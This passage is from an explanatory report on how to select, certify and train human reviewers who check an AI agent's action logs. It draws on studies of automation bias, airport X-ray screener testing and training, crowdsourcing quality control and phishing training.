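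The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) fully describes a preliminary experiment with 192 online participants. Each answered four questions, one of which the AI had got wrong. For each question, they guessed first, then discussed it with an AI model and gave a final answer. Half also read two AI-written arguments beforehand, one for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%.

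These overall scores don't show how many errors people caught. Of the 192 wrong AI answers, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 cases, or 38%. But they also rejected about 100 of the 576 correct answers, which is why they did worse than the AI alone. The 72 successes overstate how well participants caught errors. In 20 of them, the AI gave the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the AI or pieced the answer together from what it told them. The rest were mostly luck or slips.

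Reading arguments for both sides did help when the AI was wrong, and those are the cases a reviewer is there to catch. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would have dismissed the method.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received six questions to research, which the AI had written to help them check its answer. This guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

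People in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after searching than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' notes fit that explanation. Several took the absence of a contradiction as proof. One, who had struggled to follow a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

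That last comment also fits a simpler explanation. If an AI is usually right and a search turns up nothing against it, some extra confidence is reasonable, and a person who doesn't understand the law of evidence won't recognise a contradiction when they read it. The searches were of some use, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A separate group of ten people answered the same questions using only web search, without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and the group was very small. Still, some people without expertise could find the right answer in the time allowed. The scores of those who had seen the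 AI's answers varied much less than the web-search group's, and most were close to the AI's own 75%.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result well either. The later participants in the main experiment could earn $15 for every correct answer, and they scored about the same as the earlier ones, who had no bonus. Poor guidance partly explains it. Experts examined the guidance for the 12 questions that the AI had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

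Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone. On factual questions, the participants who talked to the AI least were the most accurate. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers on the rest. This approach raises the score, but it catches the AI's errors only on questions the reviewer can already answer, which are few for a novice.

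### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to machines, so it is narrower than confirmation bias, which can favour any belief. Researchers studying pilots and cockpit systems described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A reviewer who passes the kettle refund because the software raised no alert makes an omission error.

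To show that people defer to a machine because it is a machine, an experiment has to compare it with a human source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The proposed mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

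When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. This difference of 0.20 points (14%) grew to 0.30 points (22%) after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

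Most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with the AI label, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents the result as a flaw in human oversight of AI. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points away from the fair one. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark were still 1.4 points away on average, even though they could see which answers were right and wrong. People seem to stay close to any proposed answer, and the AI label added a little to that. Warning reviewers about automation bias, as the AI Act's wording encourages, would therefore address the smaller part of the problem.

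Reviewers might be less swayed by an AI's answer if they write down their own first. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had to do this and still moved towards the AI's answer. However, their first guesses in the preliminary experiment were right only 55% of the time, so they had little reason to stick to them. A reviewer who knows the shop's refund rules would have more reason to stick to their own answer.

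It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Teachers' ratings of the marker's ability and responsibility statistically accounted for much of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, and may have adjusted them to justify the mark they gave. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, so the experiment can't show how deference changes as teachers gain experience with a particular system.

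People become warier of an AI after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten diagrams made by an AI tool, with one, three or five of them wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But people have to know about the errors to become warier. A reviewer who misses an error counts it as a success, so trust in the agent can grow while the agent is making mistakes.

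### How far skill protects reviewers

Skilled people catch more faults than beginners, but they still miss many. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python repaired 16.7% of silent faults, compared with 39.1% for self-rated intermediate programmers and 57.1% for self-rated advanced programmers. There were only six beginners, who repaired roughly 2 of 12 cases (95% confidence interval 2% to 48%), and seven advanced programmers, who repaired roughly 8 of 14 (29% to 82%). The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

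*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a similar pattern among 27 radiologists. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures don't predict performance in a clinic. But an employer who tested the three groups only on cases where the advice was right would have seen almost no difference between them.

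*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more as output becomes harder to check. Both findings are a concern for novices, who find most output hard to check.

Reviewers who are at ease with technology still need to know the task. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, and no detectable effect on the others. Direct comparisons between these groups were less conclusive, so the result doesn't show that such people make worse reviewers, but it does give employers a reason not to choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI.

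The experiments differ in whom they tested and in what those people had to check:

| Experiment | Participants | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, from beginners to advanced | Code that an agent had written |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers with varied experience | Single AI-written assertions |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 working teachers | One proposed mark |
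| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists with varied experience | Suggested ratings of mammograms |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 online participants and 106 freelancers, mostly novices in the subjects | AI answers to two-choice questions |

The results for skilled people show that hiring experts would not remove the problem, but they are weaker evidence of how badly novices would do. Recchia and colleagues' participants are the best match for novice reviewers, but they judged finished answers and had 20 minutes for each in the main experiment. Only the six Python beginners in these experiments were both near-novices and checking an agent's work, and even they could read and write simple programs.

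## Entry tests, certification and continuing checks

Some people are much better than others at finding faults, so an employer can catch more faults by choosing who reviews. It can give qualification tests, which people must pass to start or continue reviewing, at three points. An aptitude test before hiring helps identify people who are likely to become good reviewers. A competence test after training shows whether trainees are ready to work alone. Continuing checks measure reviewers' performance on the job and can lead to retraining or suspension.

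| Gate | What it measures | At an airport | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Ability that does not depend on training | Finding guns and knives in X-ray images | Finding broken rules in short logs from an everyday setting |
| After training | Skill in the job itself | Finding every kind of prohibited item | Finding faults in the shop's own logs |
| On the job | Whether the skill lasts | Planted images, repeat tests | Planted faults, repeat tests |

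### The X-Ray Object Recognition Test

The best evidence on aptitude tests comes from airports. In the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, applicants look at 256 black-and-white images of bags for four seconds each and say whether each bag is harmless. Half of the bags contain a gun or a knife, which novices can recognize without special knowledge. The test is hard because some weapons are rotated or lie under other objects, and some bags are very full. Schwaninger (2005), in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, reported very large differences between the best and worst of 284 job applicants. Zurich airport has used the test in hiring since 2004.

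In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening*, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) compared 101 screeners hired with the test, who had worked for about a year, with 453 hired without it. Both groups had passed a colour-blindness test, an English test and an interview. Everyone then took a second test with a wider range of items, including explosives and chemicals, and those hired with the test scored clearly higher. After adjustment for age and experience, the hiring method accounted for about 7% of the remaining variation in scores (η² = .07).

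A trial that randomly assigned applicants to be selected with or without the test would be much stronger evidence. The two groups here differed in many ways. The newer recruits averaged 35 years old and the others 49, and 70% of the newer recruits were men, compared with 31% of the others. The adjustment also changed the result a great deal. The unadjusted figures imply that the hiring method accounted for about 28% of the variation, so most of the raw gap may have come from age and experience.

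Even the adjusted figure is uncertain. Everyone recruited under the old procedure had worked for at least two years, so the researchers had nobody from that group with one year's experience to compare with the new recruits. The new recruits may also have had different training. The outcome was a score on another computer test rather than the share of weapons that the screeners stopped at a checkpoint.

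Hardmeier and colleagues also reported that, among 86 screeners, scores on the Object Recognition Test had a correlation of .41 with detection of planted images at work over 17 months. With so few people, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about .22 and .57. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .41 means that 63% of the people in the top half on the test will be in the top half at work, compared with 50% of people chosen at random. An employer that relied on the test alone would therefore still hire many below-average screeners.

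The second test, which covers what screeners learn in training, correlated .54 with detection at work. The difference from .41 could be due to chance, but it makes sense to test people again after training. A multiple-choice quiz on airport security regulations correlated only about .26 with either image test. Someone can know the rules and still be poor at spotting prohibited items, so a quiz on refund policy would be a weak test of whether a reviewer notices the wrong kettle.

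### Who finds rare targets

People also differ in how well they find things that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In the paper's own experiment, 141 students searched for a letter T among 23 shapes that looked like an L. They found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one, but only 40% when one in ten did.

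The researchers then looked for traits that predicted success with the rare targets. They measured how many coloured squares each student could remember, how well the student's attention held up over 15 minutes, how quickly it moved to a new place, and five personality traits. The best predictor by far was performance on the same search task with common targets, which correlated at .67 with performance on rare ones. It alone accounted for about 45% of the differences between students. Adding memory, sustained attention, attention shifting and introversion raised the figure to 52%.

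The students who did well on the task with common targets also raised fewer false alarms with rare ones, so they weren't just more inclined to report a target. They took longer before deciding that a display contained no target. Peltier and Becker suggest that good searchers are people who don't give up early.

This helps employers because a realistic test is impractical when one action in 1,000 contains a fault. A test in which half of the cases contain faults can still show who is better at finding them, even though it inflates catch rates. The result calls for caution, however, because the students did both searches in one session and the rare targets were far more common than faults in a good agent's work. The researchers also chose the predictors and measured their success on the same 141 people, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are.

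A test that resembles the job works better than an abstract one. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019) gave a letter search and a simulated baggage task to 128 students and 112 airport screeners. The screeners were no better than the students at finding letters but much better at finding weapons. Within each group, scores on the two tasks correlated at only about .35, so a letter search would be a poor way to choose screeners.

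Tests of general ability also risk turning away older applicants without improving weapon detection. Among the 112 screeners, older people scored lower on tests of mental speed (a correlation of −.36), but age had almost no relation to how well they detected weapons (−.05). Older screeners did take longer over each image.

### How Europe certifies X-ray screeners

Aviation law is much more specific than the AI Act about how to test people. The EU's 2015 aviation security regulation requires employers to assess applicants' abilities and aptitudes during recruitment and before probation ends, though it doesn't name a test. Recruits must then complete their training before working unsupervised.

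The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) rewrote the rules on certification with effect from 1 January 2026. To qualify, a person who operates X-ray equipment must pass:

- a theory test or an interview before a panel;
- a practical test of the tasks in the job;
- a standardised image test, with images of varying difficulty that cover every relevant category of prohibited item.

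Under the 2015 regulation, X-ray screeners must requalify at least every three years. They repeat the theory and image tests, and the authority arranges an assessment of either their work or their practical skills. Those who don't requalify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their authorisation. Between certifications, screeners must do regular image training and testing, and the results can count towards requalification.

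The 2025 amendment also allows public authorities to engage a training institute to certify screeners, but the institute must be independent of the companies that employ screeners and of the instructors who teach them. An instructor may run the practical test only if the authority approves the procedure, receives the results and checks the quality. Without these rules, a company short of staff has a reason to make its test easier, and so does a trainer whose reputation depends on the pass rate.

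The regulation requires competence "to an acceptable level" but sets no pass mark, and it leaves each country to standardise the process. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the aviation rules but left certification as it was. More detail may come from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body whose *Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities* (2026) announces guidance on the theory and practical tests.

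These rules are a good model for employers of AI reviewers because they combine entry tests, certification and continuing checks, and keep the tester independent of the employer. They are not evidence that certification raises catch rates. Showing that would require comparing certified screeners with similar people who had the same training but no test.

### Qualification tests and hidden questions in data annotation

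Companies and researchers who pay online workers to label data have less time for each recruit, and they use shorter versions of the same checks. *WebQA* (2021), a project that collected questions about texts and images, trained workers with a tutorial and selected them with a qualification task. Staff then spot-checked each batch of work, sent feedback and removed workers who failed repeatedly. In the larger operation described in *I'm Not Mad* (2021), researchers examined tens of thousands of trial responses by hand, admitted 834 workers, and kept sampling their work for months in case the quality fell.

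Checking work by hand is slow, so many employers hide "gold" questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary ones. Software can then score the responses. A planted fault is a gold question that the overseer should flag, and a fair check also needs gold questions without faults. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods, notes that measuring people may improve their work, so gold questions may help even when nobody fails.

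Some workers have to be removed even though they aren't cheating. *POQue* (2022), a collection of annotated stories, removed 26 workers. Ten had obviously made no honest effort, but the other 16 still didn't follow the instructions after repeated feedback. Those 16 seemed to be trying, so threats or bonuses probably wouldn't have helped them.

Most projects combine several measures, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The closest thing to a comparison is *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019), in which workers wrote questions and answers about who did what in a sentence. The researchers picked people who had done reasonably well in an open trial round, gave them guidelines and two rounds of practice with detailed feedback, and kept the best. These workers identified 2.9 roles per verb at a cost of 54 cents. An earlier project without this selection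 had found 2.3 valid roles for about 51 cents. Selection and training together may therefore have helped workers find more roles at nearly the same cost, but the researchers also changed the annotation procedure and did not randomly assign workers to the two projects.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of published datasets, found that only 18% reported training their annotators, 8% reported giving them feedback and 4% mentioned an additional financial incentive. The true figures are probably higher, since researchers don't always report these practices. Employers can pay bonuses for accuracy only when they know which answers are right, as *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) points out. For an agent's reviewers, that restricts such bonuses to planted faults and cases that an expert has checked. It is also unclear whether bonuses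 would help, since the one in Recchia and colleagues' experiment made no visible difference.

### Applicants and annotators who use AI

Applicants may now use AI to answer an online test, in which case the test measures the AI model's ability rather than theirs. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they used AI for open-ended questions.

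The two most common clues were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of the 44 researchers. Neither proves AI use, and AI answers can pass ordinary quality checks. Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks, but it still happened. The survey covered written answers. AI use should be even harder to detect when reviewers only click "approve" or "reject", because there is no writing style to examine.

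A reviewer who secretly passes the logs to an AI model could keep a good score on the gold questions while missing the same faults as the agent under review, because the model may share the agent's blind spots. The safest course is to hold at least the competence test in a supervised room or on a locked computer. If the employer lets reviewers use an AI assistant at work, it makes sense to test them with and without it.

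AI can also distort the answer key. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled texts in tasks that call for personal judgement, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made the workers more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its score on one label rose by .56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If experts write the key for a reviewers' test by approving an AI's answers, applicants will score well for agreeing with the AI, whether or not it is right. The experts should judge each case before they see any AI's answer.

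### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose the shop's test contains 20 faults and a reviewer must catch 18 to pass. A reviewer with a true catch rate of p catches exactly k of the 20 with probability

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults out of 20. Adding up the results for 18, 19 and 20 gives the chance of passing. For a reviewer who catches 80% of faults in the long run, it is about 21%. For one who catches 95%, it is about 92%. The table shows how other rules would change the odds.

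| Rule for passing | True catch rate 80% | True catch rate 90% | True catch rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 21% | 68% | 92% |
| 18 of 20, with one retake | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 18 of 20 on two separate tests | 4% | 46% | 85% |
| 45 of 50 | 5% | 62% | 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.6% | 58% | 99% |

A retake lets good reviewers who had a bad day try again, but it nearly doubles the weak reviewer's chance of passing. With three attempts, that chance reaches 50%. Requiring two passes keeps out more weak reviewers but also rejects more good ones. Only a longer test reduces both errors. Even then, people whose true catch rate is exactly the 90% pass mark have about a 50% chance of passing. These figures assume that each sitting uses new faults. If faults are reused, people who remember them will score higher without having become better reviewers.

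How much harm a short test does depends on who applies. Say 100 people apply, of whom 80 are weak and would catch 80% of faults, and 20 are strong and would catch 95%. If the test has 20 items and a pass mark of 18, about 16 weak and 18 strong applicants pass, so nearly half of the new team is weak. The team catches 88% of faults on average, compared with 83% for a team hired at random. If the test has 100 items and a pass mark of 90, almost everyone who passes is strong, and the average rises to 95%.

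If a test has as many sound logs as faulty ones, and each log takes two minutes to read, the 20-fault test takes about 80 minutes and the 100-fault test takes almost seven hours. The shop also needs a limit on false alarms, which makes the test harder to pass. Ana, who catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound work, passes the 20-fault test 68% of the time. If the shop also allows no more than two false alarms on 40 sound logs, her chance falls to 46%.

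Strict tests also require more recruits. The QA-SRL project trained 30 people and kept 11. Each trainee spent about two paid hours on the training and took up half an hour of a trainer's time. At that rate, an organization that needs 40 reviewers would have to train 109 people, which would take about 218 hours of their time and 55 hours of the trainers' time. The expense is small if the training is short, but if it lasts two weeks, the organization would do better to put a strict test before the training than after it.

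Continuing checks raise the same problem every month. Suppose the shop plants 20 faults a month in each reviewer's queue and suspends anyone who catches fewer than 18. Only about 1% of reviewers with an 80% catch rate would go three months without being suspended, but 61% of reviewers with a 95% catch rate would also be suspended at least once in a year by chance. If the shop suspends people only after two bad months in a row, it would suspend about 6% of the stronger reviewers in a year and still catch 76% of the weaker ones within three months. After a single bad month, the shop would do better to check more of the person's work.

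### A test for reading action logs

None of the aptitude tests above involves an action log, so they can guide the design of one for reviewers but can't show who would do the job well. The Object Recognition Test avoids the need for training by using weapons that everyone recognises. A log test could do the same with rules that anyone can learn in a minute. For example, an applicant might read that a library never renews a book that another member has reserved, and then check this log:

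1. Read request: member wants to renew a bird guide.
2. Open account: four books on loan, none overdue.
3. Check title: one reservation, by another member.
4. Renew loan for 21 days. Loan system: success.
5. Send confirmation.

In one test item, the applicant would have to mark line 4 of a log and say which rule it breaks. Other items could contain a skipped step, a wrong amount, or a series of permitted actions that looks suspicious as a whole. About half of the logs should be sound, and some of those should look odd. A generous time limit would avoid turning away people who are slow but careful.

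It is less clear whether to add tests of memory or attention. Burgoyne et al. (2025) argue that attention control, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal despite distractions, helps people learn new skills and should matter for military training. They cite an experiment in which novice pianists with better working memory played a piece better after 12 minutes to learn it. But in Peltier and Becker's experiment, such measures added little to a sample of the task itself. An employer with an hour for each applicant should probably spend most of it testing them on logs.

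Before relying on such a test, the employer has to find out whether it predicts how well reviewers catch faults at work. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this for a computerised set of tests it developed for hiring air traffic controllers, and published a long report on the evidence for their validity. A smaller study would be enough to start with. The employer could give the test to everyone it hires, ignore the scores when hiring, and later compare them with each reviewer's catch rate on planted faults. With about 85 reviewers, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3. If the employer hired only the top scorers, their scores would be so close together that even a good test might seem useless.

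## Training that improves detection

Training courses differ greatly in how well they teach people to notice faults. Airport screeners who practise on a computer for 20 minutes a week become much better at finding bombs in X-ray images, but office workers trained on fraudulent e-mail go on clicking almost as often as before. Few researchers have directly tested training for reviewers of AI agents, so the reasons for this difference are useful for designing a course for them.

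### How airport screeners practise

X-Ray Tutor, a training program for screeners, adapts to each trainee. It shows each image of a bag for 15 seconds. The trainee clicks on anything prohibited, marks the bag as OK or not OK, and rates their confidence. The program immediately gives the right answer. If the bag contained a prohibited item, the item flickers, and the trainee can open a photograph of it and an X-ray image taken from the usual angle. In a 20-minute session, a trainee sees 150 to 300 bags.

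The first weapons appear in simple bags, mostly uncovered and at an angle that makes them easy to recognise. Once a trainee reliably finds a weapon, the program rotates it, then covers it with other objects, then puts it in fuller bags. It tracks progress for each weapon separately, so a trainee can be advanced with pistols while still learning to recognise a gas spray. It also makes new combinations from hundreds of weapons and more than 6,000 bags, so trainees can't succeed by remembering which bag held which weapon.

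Researchers tested the program at two mid-sized European airports, with 209 screeners at one and 163 at the other. About half of the screeners at each airport used it for roughly 20 minutes a week. The others reportedly spent the same time on conventional programs, which had fewer weapons, fixed images and no adaptation. Everyone took the same test at the start, after three months and after six months. The test showed each of 128 bags twice, once with a prohibited item and once without.

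After three months, the adaptive groups at both airports scored about one standard deviation higher than the comparison group on d′, a measure of how well people tell faults from sound items. The average adaptive trainee therefore scored above roughly 85% of the comparison group. One of the conventional programs produced no improvement, and the other produced only a small one. The adaptive groups improved most on home-made bombs, which they found much harder to detect than guns at the start but slightly easier after six months. They improved least on knives, which are small and have few distinctive features.

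The test also measured whether practice with some weapons helps people find others, which is called transfer. Half the weapons in the test were in the training library, and the other half only resembled them. After three months, screeners at the first airport had improved by 1.2 standard deviations on the weapons they had practised with and by 0.9 on the others. At the second airport, the figures were 1.8 and 1.2.

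This transfer may be narrow, because each unpractised weapon was similar in shape to a practised one. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, detection fell sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the familiar ones. A reviewer who has practised with a refund for the wrong kettle would probably notice a refund for the wrong toaster, but might miss a refund the agent paid twice.

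The program differed from the conventional ones in adaptation, library size and variety, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The researchers don't mention assigning screeners to the programs at random, and they had an interest in the result. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* presents X-Ray Tutor as CASRA's own product, and CASRA (2021) names Adrian Schwaninger, a co-author of the screener studies, as its chairman. The gains are large enough that they probably reflect a real effect, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

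### What practice improves

A screener can miss a bomb by never looking at it, or by looking at it and not recognising it. Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, tried to find out which of these problems practice reduces. They compared 98 screeners who had used X-Ray Tutor for six months with 95 who had not, and used their response times to separate searching from everything else:

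P(found by time t) = P_d × [1 − e^(−(t − N)/S)]

P_d is the share of weapons that the screener eventually finds, S is the average search time, and N is the time taken to recognise the object, decide and click. For example, a screener with P_d = 90%, S = 3 seconds and N = 2 seconds would have found 57% of the weapons after five seconds. Practice should reduce N if it makes people better at recognising objects, and S if it teaches them where to look.

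Trained screeners had a clearly shorter N for all four kinds of item, but a shorter S only for home-made bombs and, slightly, for miscellaneous items such as gas sprays. Across all items, after adjustment for age, gender and experience, training accounted for 31% of the remaining variation in N but only 4% in S. Koller and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people learning to find knives got better at recognising them but did not scan more effectively.

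The trained screeners detected more threats, especially home-made bombs. Training accounted for 46% of the remaining variation in scores for these bombs, compared with 18% for guns and 12% for knives. The trained screeners also raised fewer false alarms, so they had not simply become more willing to stop a bag. Koller and colleagues tested both groups only after the training, so the trained group may have been better from the start, although the groups were of similar age and had about three years' experience on average.

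This result limits what reviewers of agents can expect from the same kind of practice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed an agent's silent faults most often because they checked the wrong thing. Practice that mainly speeds up recognition would help a reviewer who sees both kettle prices and misreads them, but it would be less help to one who checks the delivery date and never compares the items. A course for reviewers therefore has to teach which lines to compare as well as what a fault looks like.

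### How much practice people need

The largest study of screener training followed 5,717 Canadian screeners for four years. They took a detection test every year and practised for varying amounts of time between tests. Those who practised more improved more, for all four kinds of prohibited item. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) describes the relationship as logarithmic, with large gains up to about 50 hours. This means each doubling of practice adds the same amount, so going from 5 to 10 hours helps as much as going from 25 to 50. More motivated screeners may have practised more, in which case the curve overstates the effect of practice.

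A screener who trains for 20 minutes a week needs almost three years to accumulate 50 hours. According to Chavaillaz and colleagues, EU rules require a minimum of six hours of image training and testing every six months, and a screener who does only the minimum needs more than four years. But the early hours help the most, so even someone who stays for only a few months can benefit.

Hours are also a poor unit for comparing screeners with reviewers of agents. In six months of weekly sessions, a screener judges roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bags. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each log would judge about 260 logs in the same time, and would need about 130 hours to judge 4,000. The number of cases isn't a fair comparison either, because a log contains more to learn from than a bag. Still, a course for reviewers can't rely on repetition alone, so it has to choose its cases more carefully.

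### Why phishing training does so little

Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing e-mails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake, a method called embedded training. It resembles training agent reviewers in that employees have to notice a rare problem in a stream of ordinary text while doing other work.

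Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked a phishing link. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of e-mail made a far larger difference, with fewer than 2% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31% clicking on one about holiday policy.

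Most people spent little time on the training pages. More than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and only 24% ended with the training completed. The four training groups had about 15,800 members and made 15,332 visits in eight months, an average of about one per person. More than 40% of the members never saw a page because they never clicked.

Some pages asked questions about an example e-mail, and others only displayed advice. Among people who received the question pages, those who completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who didn't. Completing an advice page was not linked to lower odds, and people who completed several advice pages became more likely to click with each one. These comparisons are weaker than the main one, because people chose whether to finish a page, and only those who clicked repeatedly could complete several.

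Two trials at other organisations help explain the small effect. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make people more resistant and could even make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then tested the effects of the lesson and the reminder separately, with 4,554 employees and three simulated e-mails over six weeks. Some employees who clicked received training material, while others received only a warning about possible consequences, which worked at least as well. Training the next day worked as well as training on the spot, and rewards for reporting suspicious e-mails made no visible difference.

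Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from reminding people of the threat, since few read the material and the most frequent clickers found nothing new in it. A reminder could also explain part of the programmers' gain in the second round, because by then they had seen how many faults they had missed.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 campaigns with 19,341 university employees, suggests that the wording of the feedback matters. Of the people who had clicked on one simulated e-mail, 20% clicked on the next one, compared with 9% of the others. Most of this difference comes from differences between the people themselves, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the feedback page raised later clicking by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect was greater when the next e-mail used similar persuasion.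 Pages that urged people to report such messages, or used emotional or rule-of-thumb framing, largely removed this effect. Pages that marked the clues in the e-mail slightly increased it.

The university did not assign training at random, so the estimate relies on statistical adjustment. It should still concern anyone who plans to teach reviewers only by highlighting the error in a log. The more successful pages also told people what to do next time.

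These programmes differ from the screeners' practice in almost every respect:

| | Adaptive practice for screeners | Embedded phishing training |
|---|---|---|
| Who practises | Everyone, in scheduled sessions | Only people who click |
| Amount of practice | Hundreds of judgments an hour | Often a few seconds on one page |
| Feedback | After right and wrong answers | After mistakes only |
| What people learn | Unfamiliar shapes | Mostly advice they already know |
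| How researchers measure success | A test that people know they are taking | E-mails that arrive during ordinary work |

The last row weakens the case for the screeners' training. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often found that people scored higher on security quizzes after an awareness course, while trials in ordinary working conditions found little or no benefit. Some of the screeners' improvement may also disappear at the checkpoint, where they expect almost every bag to be harmless. The two airport comparisons didn't measure performance there.

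Lack of knowledge and lack of attention probably need different remedies. Training helped screeners most with home-made bombs, which few people have seen, and less with guns, which are familiar. Office workers who already know to distrust strange links gain little from reading that advice again. Practice should help new reviewers at first, while they are learning the refund rules and the format of the logs. Once they know the job, reminders and realistic working conditions may matter more.

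### Learning how an AI goes wrong

Another approach is to teach people where a particular AI tends to fail, so they can check those places more carefully. Recchia and colleagues mention that Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 by giving people plain-language rules about when they could rely on an AI. For the refund agent, a rule might be "Check the item whenever an order contains two similar products." An employer can write rules like this only after experts have reviewed enough logs to find the patterns, and must revise them whenever a new version of the agent fails in different ways.

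Learning about an AI beforehand doesn't always improve people's results. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people played a computer game in which they and an AI each flew an aircraft and identified targets. One group first read a six-page guide to the AI's methods, strengths and weaknesses, another played a practice round with it, and the third did neither. Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest. The first two groups answered slightly more questions about the AI's behaviour correctly, but that difference could be due to chance.

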